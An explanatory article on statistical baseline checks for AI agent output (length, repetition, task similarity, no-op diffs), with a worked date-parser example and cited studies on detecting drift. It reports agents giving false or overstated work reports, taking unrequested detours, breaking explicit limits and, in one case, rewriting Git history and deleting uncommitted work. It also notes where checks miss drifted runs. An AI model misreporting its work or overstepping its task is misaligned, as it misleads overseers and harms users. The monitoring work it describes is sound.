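# Statistical baseline checks for the output of AI agents: length, repetition, similarity to the task, and diffs that change nothing

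## What the checks measure and how their errors are counted

Statistical baseline checks are simple automatic tests for the output of AI agents. Each check computes a number from the output, such as its length in words or the count of repeated commands, and compares that number with a reference that the agent did not write. If the number is unusual, a person or a slower test examines the output more closely. These checks are useful because an agent can work for hours, stray from its task and still finish without an error message.

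### Agents, runs, logs and diffs

An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a search, a file editor, or a shell for running commands. After each call, the model receives the result and chooses its next step. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, from the instruction to the final output. Model outputs vary, so two runs from the same instruction can proceed quite differently.

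The software around the model logs the tool calls and their results. Because the agent does not write the log, an entry showing that a test ran is better evidence than a closing message in which the agent says it ran the test. Anthropic's guide to testing, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, makes a similar point with a flight-booking agent. The agent may end by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

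The explanations below all use one invented example. A program contains a date parser, a function that turns text such as "14 March 2026" into a date. The parser checks that the day is between 1 and 31 but ignores the month, so it accepts 30 February. An agent is told to make the parser reject 30 February. There are also records of 200 trusted runs from similar bug fixes. An earlier run counts as trusted if something other than the agent's own word, such as a test suite or a human reviewer, confirmed that it succeeded.

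When the agent finishes, a standard tool compares the program's files before and after the run and produces a diff, a list of every line added, removed or altered. A faithful run on the date parser might produce a short diff, with a few lines that look up the number of days in the month and a new test that feeds 30 February to the parser.

### What drift looks like

Drift is work that moves away from the assigned task, whether or not it ends in an error. On the date parser, the agent might do a different job, such as rewriting the parser for speed while still letting it accept 30 February. It might pad its output, adding helper functions nobody requested and a four-page explanation of the Gregorian calendar to a three-line fix. It might repeatedly open the same unchanged file. Or it might rename variables and reword comments, producing a forty-line diff that doesn't change what the program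 does.

Most of these problems occur in ordinary use. In *Wink*, Nanda, Maddila and colleagues (2026) studied about 42,800 runs of coding agents at Meta. The agent did not follow its instructions in 15.95% of the runs, a broad category that includes ignored constraints, over-explanation and excessive editing. It made unrequested changes in 6.62% and got stuck in loops in 5.21%. These percentages are estimates, because a language model assigned the labels and the team required it to be right in at least 80% of the cases it marked.

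An agent can sometimes legitimately widen its work. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) distinguishes this from drift by whether the work still serves the governing objective. For example, an agent debugging a login fault is refining its task if it updates a related security library, but has drifted if it starts speeding up unrelated database queries. The number of changed files could be the same in both cases, so a check can only flag a run as unusual, and someone still has to read it.

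### The common form of the checks

Each check computes a number from the output, compares it with a baseline, and flags the output if the number is extreme. The baseline has to come from outside the run, because an agent that has misread its task would build the same misreading into any reference it wrote.

| Check | Number | Baseline | Extreme means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | words, steps or changed lines | trusted runs | far above or below nearly all of them |
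| Repetition | repeated text or tool calls | trusted runs | far above nearly all of them |
| Similarity to the task | cosine similarity between output and task | task text | unusually low |
| No-op diff | amount of real change to the program | starting files | zero, although the diff contains edits |

For example, if almost all of the 200 trusted runs changed fewer than 60 lines, the check flags a run that changes 900. The clearest sign of repetition is a loop, in which the agent repeats a tool call with the same arguments and gets the same result. The similarity check uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such lists, treated as arrows, and it equals 1 when they point the same way.

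### Counting errors on 100 runs

Suppose a length check flags 17 of 100 bug-fixing runs. Reviewers then read all 100 and find 10 bad ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Good runs | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of all runs that are bad, here 10%. Recall is the share of bad runs that the check flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The 2 bad runs it missed are false negatives, and the 9 good runs it flagged are false positives. The false positive rate is the share of good runs that the check flags, here 9 of 90, or 10%.

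Precision is the share of flagged runs that are bad. Here it is 8 of 17, about 47%, so slightly more than half of the flagged runs are good, even though the check flags only one good run in ten. This is because good runs outnumber bad ones nine to one, and precision falls further as bad runs become rarer. Accuracy, the share of all runs that the check sorts correctly, is a poor guide when bad runs are this rare. It is 89% in the table, and a check that never flagged anything would reach 90%.

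All of these figures except the base rate change when the threshold moves. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures the score without depending on a threshold. Google's *Classification*, a page from its machine learning course, explains AUROC as the probability that a random positive example (here, a bad run) ranks above a random negative one.

The 10 bad and 90 good runs form 900 pairs, each with one bad run and one good run. The 8 flagged bad runs all rank above the 81 unflagged good runs, which puts 648 pairs in the right order. The 2 missed bad runs both rank below the 9 flagged good runs, which puts 18 pairs in the wrong order. The order of the remaining 234 pairs depends on the exact scores. If half of them are in the right order, 648 + 117 = 765 pairs are correct, and the AUROC is 765/900 = 0.85. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking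 gives 1.

Real values can be much lower. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) cites an experiment on false success in which language models judged runs from τ²-bench, a customer service simulation. Across five judges and five ways of prompting them, no combination exceeded 0.65.

### Drift and failure

The table doesn't define "bad", and studies define it differently. Usually it means that the run's outcome failed the task's test. A drifted run can pass that test. For example, the agent might make the parser reject 30 February and then rewrite the program's error messages without being asked, and the parser's tests would still pass. A faithful run can also fail if, for example, the agent makes the parser return an empty value for 30 February, which satisfies the instruction, but the test accepts only an error.

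Coding agents can pass the same task in very different ways. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that solved the same task from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs with tests. One took 10 steps with no failed actions, and the other took 49, with repeated failures and recoveries. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) scored 1,136 passing runs on tasks from the same collection by comparing each with other passing runs of its task. It classed 122 (10.7%) as "Lucky Passes", in which the agent retried blindly, undid its own progress, skipped verification or worked in a muddled order. That share depends on the paper's cutoff of 47 points out of 100, and it ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across eight models.

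On τ²-bench the share is higher still, though the violations are often more minor. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs with a perfect outcome score and found at least one broken procedural rule in 48 of them (83%). In one case, the agent did a sum in its text when a rule required it to use a calculator tool. None of these percentages measures how often agents drift, because an agent that skips the calculator or retries blindly may still be working on the right task throughout.

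Some classifications do separate the two. *TrajAD* (2026) distinguishes task failure from runs that succeed with redundant steps, and from runs in which the agent continues after finishing the task. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) lists kinds of passing runs that should not count as passes, including runs that edit many files clearly outside the task.

When an agent does what it was asked and still fails, the test is often faulty. Anthropic reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found several tasks in its own benchmark that asked agents to reach a stated score, while the grading required them to exceed it. Claude lost marks for following the instruction, and models that ignored the stated goal did better. On CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. One fault was that the grader rejected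 "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after the grading was fixed and the software around the model was replaced with a less restrictive version.

Most of the available evidence concerns failure rather than drift. A test suite labels runs as pass or fail automatically, but to label a run as drifted, someone has to decide what the agent should have been doing. Recall measured on failed runs cannot be used as an estimate of recall on drifted runs.

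In *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had experts define the expected path through the available agents and tools for each request to two systems, a stock-market assistant and a research-writing assistant. A script then marked departures from that path as drift, and also marked cycles and errors. Detectors using 16 features, such as token counts, durations and numbers of steps, reached accuracies of up to 98% on the first system and 95% on the second. High accuracy was easier to reach because more than 60% of the runs in each set were anomalous, and any second call to the same tool counted as a cycle, so a plain count of steps already came close to the label.

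The misses are more informative. On the stock-market data, the best detector missed 13 of 438 anomalous runs. The hard cases included short runs that had drifted without a cycle or an error and whose numbers looked normal. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* describes the same difficulty with omissions, which look like ordinary text and tool use. An agent that fixed the wrong small bug in the date parser would produce a similar run, with normal length, no loops, vocabulary close to the task's, and a diff that changes the program.

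### Measuring drift by what an agent does

Asking an agent whether it is still on task produces more of the agent's own text. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, scored its actions instead. They gave an agent a simulated stock portfolio and a goal, for example low carbon emissions, and then showed it news and emails that favoured a competing goal, profit. Every stock suited one goal or the other, so the purchases themselves revealed which goal the agent was serving. The score was

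drift through actions = φ(baseline) − φ(run), or 0 if the difference is negative,

where φ is the share of the available budget that the agent put into stocks suited to its assigned goal. The baseline was a separate run of the same model without the pressure. An agent that invested 80% of its budget correctly in the baseline run and 60% under pressure scored 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

In a harder version, the agent had to pursue the other goal for a while and then return to its own, which meant selling the stocks it had collected in the meantime. At the end, the researchers also asked it to name its goal. The four models' answers broadly matched their behaviour, with one exception. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named a wrong goal in 240 runs, but it scored 0.72 for drift through inaction in the most difficult setting because it left the old stocks unsold.

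Arike and colleagues advised against using their test to compare later models, and it did become too easy. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated it with newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift* and saw almost no drift under the original pressure. However, many of these models did drift when they took over a run in which the older GPT-4o mini had already drifted. After a change of goals, most of them identified the right goal and put new money into the right stocks, but didn't sell the old ones.

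For coding agents, a check can use the files in place of trades. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave agents a standing rule, such as exporting user records with the setting `anonymize=False`, and searched the code for that setting after each of 12 requests. They found this text search more reliable than a language model acting as judge, but it could not show why an agent had broken the rule. In some runs without any pressure, the search found violations where the judge, which looked only for deliberate ones, found none. Saebo and colleagues suspect that the agents in these runs had tried to follow the rule and made mistakes.

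## Choosing a baseline the agent did not write

An agent's plan, closing report and description of a pull request (a proposed set of changes that a reviewer accepts or rejects) are the easiest texts to compare its output with, but they tend to share any misreading of the task that affected the output. If the agent working on the date parser misreads its task as making the parser faster, its plan, diff and report can agree perfectly while the parser still accepts 30 February.

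### Descriptions that match their diffs

Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, measured how closely agents' pull-request descriptions match their diffs. They compared embeddings of the two for 24,014 accepted pull requests, using CodeBERT, a model trained on code and ordinary text. The median cosine similarity was 0.94, and half of the scores lay between 0.91 and 0.96. Human-written pull requests had almost the same median. A score that is high for nearly every pull request is of little use as a check, and this one does not take the assigned task into account.

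The comparison has a narrower use in catching false descriptions, though an accurate description of the wrong work would pass. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, scored 23,247 pull requests on whether the description's length suited the amount of changed code, whether the agent had changed the kinds of file it mentioned, and whether the wording suited the type of task. Of these, 406 (1.7%) scored as clear mismatches, with rates from 0.4% for the agent Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. On 600 hand-labelled cases, the score's recall was 55% and its precision 74%, while an embedding comparison had a precision of 8%. Among 432 descriptions that annotators judged wholly or partly wrong, the most common fault (45.4%) was claiming a change that the agent had not made.

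### Plan, log and report in 5,851 sessions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' accounts of their work with their logs. They used 5,851 sessions, containing 355,942 tool calls, from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' conversations with coding agents. A session can leave three records: the plan the agent states, the log of its tool calls, and its final message, which the authors treat as its report. To make prose comparable with tool calls, they turned each record into a sequence of action types, such as read, write and execute. Two of their measures are

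divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) / (number of planned steps)

omission = 1 − (logged actions that the report mentions) / (all logged actions)

where LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that occurs in both records in the same order, with gaps allowed.

In the date parser task, the agent might plan to read the parser, edit it and run the tests. It then reads and edits the parser, and reads and edits a second file, but never runs the tests. Two of the three planned steps occur in the log in order, so divergence is 1 − 2/3 = 0.33. If the agent reports that it read the parser, fixed it and ran the tests, its report matches the plan exactly, including the tests it never ran, but mentions only two of the four logged actions, so omission is 0.5.

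In the 5,115 sessions with both a log and a usable report, the report omitted an average of 90.6% of the executed actions. Much of this is unavoidable, because the median session had 59 actions and the median report had only four claims. The measure also compares only the last message with the log of the whole session, so it can count work as omitted even if the agent described it in an earlier reply. The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

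Divergence from the plan averaged 0.357 in the 2,646 sessions with a recoverable plan, and agents dropped an average of 27.7% of their planned steps. Divergence did not predict whether the developer later changed the agent's code (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35). This is a good reason not to use the agent's plan as a baseline. An agent may leave its plan because it has learned something from the code, and a divergence check would flag that run as readily as one that had drifted.

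The paper also measures whether reports are closer to the plan or to the log. The measure is the share of the report's steps that occur in order in the plan, minus the share that occur in order in the log. In the example this gives 3/3 − 2/3 = 0.33, and a positive value means that the report is closer to the plan. Across 2,327 sessions the median was 0, but the value rose with divergence (rank correlation 0.55). Part of that rise follows from the definitions. When divergence is 0, the log contains the whole plan in order, so no report can match the plan better than the log. But the definitions do not force positive values at high divergence, where the typical report was closer to the plan the agent had abandoned than to the log.

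Two steps of the analysis relied on a language model, and both were checked by hand. The model extracted planned steps well enough, with an F1 of 0.81 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect), but it failed at deciding whether the log supported a claim. On 99 claims, it agreed with the human coder 56% of the time, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.185, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. It was too lenient, accepting 67% of the claims when the human accepted 36%. In one claim the human rejected, the agent reported that all tests passed, but it had only searched the test files for text and never run them.

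Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusion from the model's estimate that 35.3% of claims lacked support. The model also helped match claims to actions for the omission measure, but they argue that its leniency could only make reports look more complete than they were.

### False claims and missing detail

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, had people judge the claims instead. They annotated 435 reports from SWE-chat and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.24%). They say this percentage describes their sample, not the whole collection.

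In a separate set of 339 claims that agents conceded were wrong after a user objected, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. Agents that made such claims had often done real work. For example, one agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy", but the successful health check was for an older version.

The same team built a detector that compares each claim with the log, guided by the kinds of error they had found. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, with a precision of 91%. When the same model was given the same log but only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, with a precision of 79%.

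A true report can still leave out what a reader needs. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked a language model questions about 37 coding runs, such as which test scripts the agent had written and what each one did. Their test used all of the agent's reports up to that point, unlike the omission measure. The model scored 52.0% from the reports and 92.7% from the full record. After 30 fixes that hidden tests had confirmed, the gap was still 34.8 points. Most often the agent had mentioned the event but given too little detail to answer the question. The 37 tasks were not a random sample, though a separate set of questions, written and graded by a different model, gave a similar gap.

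An agent may announce that it will stop and then keep editing. Its reports are worth checking, but only against a record it did not write.

### The task text

The original instruction is the most direct record of what the user wanted. Comparing an output with it can reveal that the agent worked on a different subject, left out something the instruction names, or broke an explicit limit. The instruction gives little indication of how large the work should be. For example, "Make the parser reject 30 February" mentions neither tests nor leap years, so even a faithful diff will contain much that is not in the instruction.

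Instructions are also often ambiguous. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 16,118 episodes, from 20,574 sessions, in which a developer objected to an agent's work. A language model sorted the episodes, with an average accuracy of 82% against expert labels. The agent had misread the developer's intent in 26.95% of the episodes, and 44.10% of those misreadings involved an instruction with an important gap. For example, one agent took "pagination" to mean a page that keeps loading as the user scrolls, when the developer wanted separate pages to click through. Both are forms of pagination, so a similarity score probably wouldn't distinguish them.

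Explicit limits are easier to check. Agents broke an explicit limit in 38.33% of the episodes. When a limit names a file or a setting, a plain text search of the diff can find the breach. The check should use the exact wording of the instruction, saved before the run begins, rather than the agent's restatement of the task, which is part of its plan.

### Trusted runs

Trusted runs show what is usual for a kind of task. They can reveal padding and loops that the task text cannot, because instructions don't specify details such as how many times an agent should open a file.

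Trusted runs contain no information about what this user asked for, so a fix to the wrong bug can look normal. An unusual task causes the opposite error. If the program has 40 copies of the parser, a correct fix changes 40 files and looks extreme. Faults in the trusted runs also become part of the baseline. If most of the 200 runs added a helper function that nobody needed, another unneeded helper will look normal.

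### The starting files

A diff against a copy of the starting files shows what the agent changed, regardless of what the agent reports. It can reveal a deleted test, an edit to an unrelated file, or edits that leave the program's behaviour unchanged. It misses effects outside the files, such as a sent message or an altered database record, and doesn't show whether the user wanted the changes.

The copy has to include any edits the developer had not yet saved to the project's history, or the diff will show them as the agent's. Xu and colleagues saved a snapshot of the files at four points in each run, as commits in the version-control system Git. Before running the hidden tests on a snapshot, they restored the original versions of the relevant test files so that an agent's changes to those files could not affect the result.

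### Records kept elsewhere

Bug tickets, booking databases and deployment records exist independently of the run, and reviewers can use them to answer questions that they can't answer from the files. When an agent called a service "deployed and healthy", the deployment record showed which version was running.

*Agent Distraction* (Saccone and Garikapati, 2026) uses bug tickets to measure one kind of drift across millions of sessions at Google. Programmers often leave TODO comments with a bug number as reminders of later work, and many of these comments stay in the code long after someone has fixed the bug. Saccone and Garikapati looked for sessions in which an agent read such a comment and then acted on that bug number. They checked whether the user's prompt had asked for work on the bug and whether its ticket was open or closed.

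Agents came across such comments in 13% of the sessions in which they read files. They acted on the comment in 6% of these encounters, and 83% of those actions were unprompted. Of the unprompted actions, 41% pursued a closed ticket. In one case, the agent investigated a bug that someone had fixed in 2023. Another 57% concerned an open bug that the user had not mentioned. In most of these open-bug cases the agent only looked up the bug, but in 39% it edited code.

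Sessions with an unprompted detour had 70% more steps, used 77% more tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and kept the developer waiting 105% longer. These figures are adjusted for developer, task type, model tier, number of files read and other factors. They are only associations, because a task that is hard in some unmeasured way could produce both a long session and a detour.

The method works because the bug number links the log to the ticket. These figures would not include drift that leaves no such identifier, such as an unrequested speed-up of the date parser. Ticket status can also be misleading. When Google used agents to remove outdated TODO comments, a closed ticket did not prove that a comment was obsolete, so the agents also had to check the history of the bug and the file.

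### Keeping a baseline sound

Trusted runs need outside confirmation because failed runs among them can weaken the baseline. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, a check that measured the distance between a run's text and the text of 21 trusted runs had an AUROC of 0.857, which fell to 0.753 when failed runs made up 30% of the trusted set. The check averages one embedding per trusted run, so every failed run in the set shifts the average towards its own wording.

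In the same work, a language model that read the transcripts could not replace an outside test. When asked to score each run for failure from 0 to 100, it gave 640 of the 660 runs a score of 100, including all 64 successes. This result comes from one model with one prompt. Drifted runs can also pass an outside test, so someone should read a sample of the trusted runs before relying on them.

The agent must not be able to alter the baseline. Tang and colleagues found 11 episodes of damage that was hard to reverse, including one in which an agent rewrote a project's Git history and deleted uncommitted work. Such cases are rare, but one would destroy a starting copy kept only in the agent's working folder. The starting files, the instruction, the log and the figures from trusted runs belong where the agent has no write permission.

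Different types of task need separate baselines. In the customer service tests reported in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, transcript length predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.740 on airline tasks, where failing agents worked longer before giving up. On retail tasks the AUROC was 0.456, slightly worse than guessing, because failing runs were a little shorter than successful ones. A rule that flags long runs would therefore be useful for airline tasks but misleading for retail tasks.

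Different models need separate baselines too. Among the accepted pull requests that Ogenrwot and Businge studied, Copilot's were consistently small, while those of Claude Code and OpenAI Codex varied more in size. A size limit based on Copilot's pull requests would probably flag many ordinary ones from the other two.

Any change to the agent's model, instructions, tools or settings calls for a new baseline. The available measurement comes from *Structural Baselines*, which tested a mild change and used a signal from the model's internal activations, not its output. The AUROC was 0.818 for the original agent. It fell to 0.793 when the researchers made the agent's choice of words more random but kept the old baseline, and returned to 0.814 with a new one. That loss is small, but AUROC measures only how well a score ranks the runs. If a new model writes twice as much as the old one, bad runs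 may still rank above good ones even though nearly every run exceeds the old length limit. Rebuilding the baseline takes time because the new agent must first complete enough trusted runs to support a threshold.

### When the user changes the task

Users often revise a request after seeing the first results. An agent that follows the revision has not drifted, so the baseline has to follow it too. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, treat a task as a set of requirements that the user can add to, delete from or replace. They score the output against the current task, which they get by applying the changes in order. For the date parser, the user might first ask for an error message on 30 February, then ask for an empty value instead, and then add that 29 February must work in leap years. The current task is then to return an empty value for 30 February and to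 handle leap years.

Using the whole conversation as the task text would be a mistake, because it still contains the withdrawn request for an error message, and an agent that carried out that request would appear to be on task. Withdrawn requests do seem to affect agents. Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on 125 tasks, giving each task either as one final instruction or through a conversation with many revisions. The share of fully correct answers was 34 to 45 percentage points lower when the task came through a conversation with revisions. Length alone does not explain the loss, since on the same tasks, conversations of equal length without revisions scored 0.734 on average, close to the 0.778 for a single instruction, while those with revisions scored 0.469.

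Someone also has to keep the list of current requirements, and it should not be the agent under test. A separate model can do it, but it makes mistakes. In another test by Zhang and colleagues, agents scored 0.467 when such a model supplied the list and 0.549 when they received the correct list. The list should change only in response to messages from the user or someone else with authority over the task, not because of a TODO comment that the agent finds in a file.

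The files can also change during a run. In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) paused coding agents partway through a task and continued each run twice, once unchanged and once after an authorised change to the code, the tools or the request. They judged the changed version by the requirements that applied after the change, which included keeping any work that was still valid. GPT-6 Astra, the best of 17 systems, succeeded in 67.35% of the unchanged continuations and 24.79% of the changed ones.

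In one case, a collaborator added a new function while the agent was working. The agent used the function, then later removed it, and all 39 original tests still passed. A diff between the starting and final files would not show the loss either, because the function is absent from both. The software around the agent has to save a new copy of the files whenever someone else changes them to catch this kind of loss.

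## Checking length: words, steps and size of the change

A length check needs only a count from the log or the diff, and it can catch padding, long detours and agents that gave up early.

### What to count

Word or token counts measure how much text the agent wrote, step counts measure how long it worked, and counts of changed lines measure how much of the program it altered. Each count responds to a different kind of drift. A four-page explanation of a three-line fix raises the word count, but the diff stays small. An agent that keeps reopening the same file raises the step count without changing any lines.

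A step needs a fixed definition, because one command can contain many operations. In *DeployBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can get research software running, Grok-4.20 issued an average of 10.4 shell commands per task, but those commands chained together 115.3 separate parts. The definition also needs a rule for whether malformed and rejected calls count as steps. Either choice can work, as long as the same rule applies to the new run and the trusted runs.

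### A robust score on a logarithmic scale

Lengths are skewed. No run takes fewer than one step, but a few take hundreds, so most trusted runs sit close together with a long tail above them. Taking logarithms pulls in the tail and turns ratios into distances, so that a run of twice the median length and a run of half the median length are equally far from the middle. The score is

score = 0.6745 × (ln x − m) / MAD

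where x is the length of the new run and m is the median of the trusted runs' log lengths. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the trusted runs' log lengths from m. The factor 0.6745 puts the score on the same scale as ordinary standard deviations when the log lengths follow a bell curve.

For the date parser, suppose the 200 trusted runs have a median of 32 steps and a MAD of 0.35. Half of them then lie within a factor of 1.42 of the median (e to the power 0.35), or between about 23 and 45 steps. A new run takes 90 steps:

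ln 90 − ln 32 = 4.50 − 3.47 = 1.03

score = 0.6745 × 1.03 / 0.35 ≈ 2.0

On a bell curve, about 5 of the 200 trusted runs would be at least this long, so 90 steps is unusual but not alarming. Iglewicz and Hoaglin, in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, suggest treating a value as an outlier when its score is above 3.5 or below −3.5, which here would mean at least 197 steps or at most 5.

The more familiar score, which uses the mean and the standard deviation, works badly if the trusted set contains an extreme run. For example, a trusted set might have five runs of 20, 28, 32, 40 and 600 steps. On the log scale, the 600-step run raises the mean and the standard deviation so much that it lies only 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. It has little effect on the median and the MAD, so its robust score is 8.9.

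A run that changes no lines has length zero, which has no logarithm, so the usual remedy is to add 1 to every count before taking logs. If more than half of the trusted runs have exactly the same length, as can happen with one-line fixes, the MAD is zero and the score is undefined. The check can then use the new run's rank among the trusted runs instead.

### How well length separates failed runs from good ones

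*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* tests length in detail on customer service tasks. Naagarajan and Streif ran a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, on τ-bench, where an agent uses a fixed set of tools to serve a simulated airline or shop customer. A second model played the customer. The label for each run came from the final state of the database, so it didn't depend on what the agent wrote.

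Of the 660 runs, 64 succeeded, and these became the trusted runs. Naagarajan and Streif fitted their checks to the trusted runs alone and used the failure labels only afterwards, to measure how well each check had ranked the runs. When they scored a trusted run, they left it out of the reference, because a run compared with itself looks more normal than it should. Plain length needs no fitting, and it gave these AUROC values:

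| Measure | Airline | Retail | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript length | 0.740 | 0.456 | 0.640 |
| Number of steps | 0.769 | 0.585 | 0.716 |

The relationship between transcript length and outcome reversed on retail tasks. Reversing the rule there would give an AUROC of only 0.544, so transcript length was a weak predictor on those tasks in either direction. Step count kept its usual relationship to outcome on the same runs. The retail values are rough, since only 18 of the 64 successes were retail runs.

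Length was just as uneven elsewhere, with an AUROC that ranged from 0.46 to 0.82 across eleven test sets, including arithmetic and questions about financial reports. Anyone who wants to use it has to measure how well it works on their own tasks.

### Runs that are too short

The check should test both tails, because failed runs can be shorter as well as longer. Most failures in the customer service runs were omissions, in which the agent stopped before the job was done. In an earlier set from the same work, 14 of 34 failed airline runs and 13 of 110 failed retail runs consisted of a single action. In one of these runs, the agent's only action was to transfer the customer to a human.

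In the date parser example, a one-step run would score −6.7 and a four-step run −4.0. The report to the reviewer should include the sign, because the reviewer should look for missing work in a short run and for detours or padding in a long one.

A short run can also be correct. If another developer has already fixed the date parser, the agent may need only a few steps to confirm that 30 February now causes an error, and the correct diff is empty. Some τ-bench tasks also require no change to the database, and a successful run on one of them can end with the same polite hand-off as a failed run.

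### Length as the reference for other checks

Naagarajan and Streif argue that any more elaborate check should be judged by how much better it performs than length alone, because many scores rise with length as a side effect. Their main detector measures how unusual the model's internal activations are at each step and takes the highest value in the run. A run of 50 steps has more chances to produce a high value than a run of 5, even if every step is normal. Such a detector could therefore appear to work well while mostly measuring length.

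The detector did beat length, with an AUROC of 0.787 against 0.640. To find out how much of its performance was independent of length, the researchers fitted a straight line through all the runs,

expected score = a + b × ln(transcript length)

and subtracted each run's expected score from its actual score. They then recalculated the AUROC from the remainders.

Suppose the fitted line has a = 1 and b = 0.5. A 2,000-word transcript then has an expected score of 4.80, and a 200-word one has an expected score of 3.65. If their actual scores are 5.2 and 4.2, the remainders are 0.40 and 0.55. The shorter transcript is more unusual for its length, even though its raw score is lower.

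After this correction, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.787 to 0.679, losing more than a third of its margin over random guessing. A check based on text similarity, already weak at 0.551, fell to 0.543.

The correction can remove too much. Failing airline agents worked longer before they gave up, so part of the extra length of their runs resulted from the failure, and the correction subtracts that part too. A check that scores poorly after the correction may still find bad runs, but it will add little for someone who already checks length.

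### Long runs that are good

Hard tasks are the main source of false positives, because they take longer whether the agent succeeds or fails. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) compared successful and failed runs of three coding agents and found that the failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer on average. But agents also fail more often on hard tasks, so difficulty may explain part of that difference.

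*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analyzed 9,374 runs in which 19 agents attempted the same 500 bug fixes. For every agent, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 14.0% to 111.9%. The direction reversed when the paper compared runs on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not. Successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed ones 39.6, and the successful runs were longer on 63% of the tasks.

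The second comparison also has a weakness, because it compares different agents, and stronger agents may be more thorough. Each agent attempted each task only once, so we can't tell from the data whether an agent's longer attempts at a task are better than its shorter ones. Mehtiyev and Assunção advise against using length as the only signal of failure.

A length check will flag fewer good runs if it compares hard tasks with other hard tasks. *Descriptive Statistics-Based Methods for Outlier Detection in Time Series* gives the example of a 75°F temperature, which is unremarkable over a whole year but a clear anomaly in January. Similarly, 90 steps may be extreme for a one-function fix but ordinary for a fault that spans several modules. But the difficulty of a task is often unclear until someone has solved it, so the check will still flag some long, good runs.

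Runs of the same task can differ greatly in length. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026), agents repeated each task ten times on the same code, and their token use varied so much that a 10% difference on a single task could be noise. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) also reports large differences in token use between repeated runs of the same problem. A length check should therefore flag only large departures from the median.

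Diffs can be long because they contain tests and documentation. If the user asks for a test of every month and an updated manual page, a correct date parser fix might change 150 lines. Agents also often add tests and documentation without being asked. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu found in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) that the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer on SWE-bench Verified, although the agents' code was on average no less necessary than the developer's. Tests made up 61% of the extra edits and documentation 13%. Counting code, tests and documentation separately keeps a thorough set of tests from being mistaken for a sprawling fix.

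### Bad runs of ordinary length

In the date parser example, an agent that fixes the wrong bug in 32 steps, the typical number, gets a score of 0. Even a real detour may add too few steps to be flagged. The Google sessions described earlier had 70% more steps when an agent followed an old TODO comment without being asked. That increase would take a typical date parser run from 32 steps to 54 and raise its score from 0 to only 1.0. A threshold of 2 would miss it. If the log lengths of good runs followed a bell curve, a threshold of 1 would flag about 16% of them as too long, in addition to any it flagged as too short.

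A length check can miss failures in the same way. Mehtiyev and Assunção describe two agents that each took 32 steps on the same bug. One read the code first, struggled through several failed patches and reached a passing test. The other began editing on its first step, ran into one error after another and never recovered. The order of their actions distinguishes the two runs.

### When the normal length changes

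A length baseline goes out of date when the agent changes. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) compared models on the same 110 tasks with the same surrounding software. GPT-5.4 averaged 24.4 actions per run, and the later GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 12.8. If a team switched to the newer model but kept a baseline with a median of 24.4 and a MAD of 0.35, a run would need 69 actions, more than five times the new average, before its score reached 2.

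Run length also depends on the reasoning effort setting. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 31.3 actions at its lowest effort and 54.4 at the highest tested. The extra actions were mostly exploration and reading, and the number of actions after the last productive one did not grow. The agent also inspected its changes after its final edit in 12.7% of runs at the lowest setting and 66.8% at the highest. Against a baseline set before the effort was raised, these more careful runs would fall closer to the threshold.

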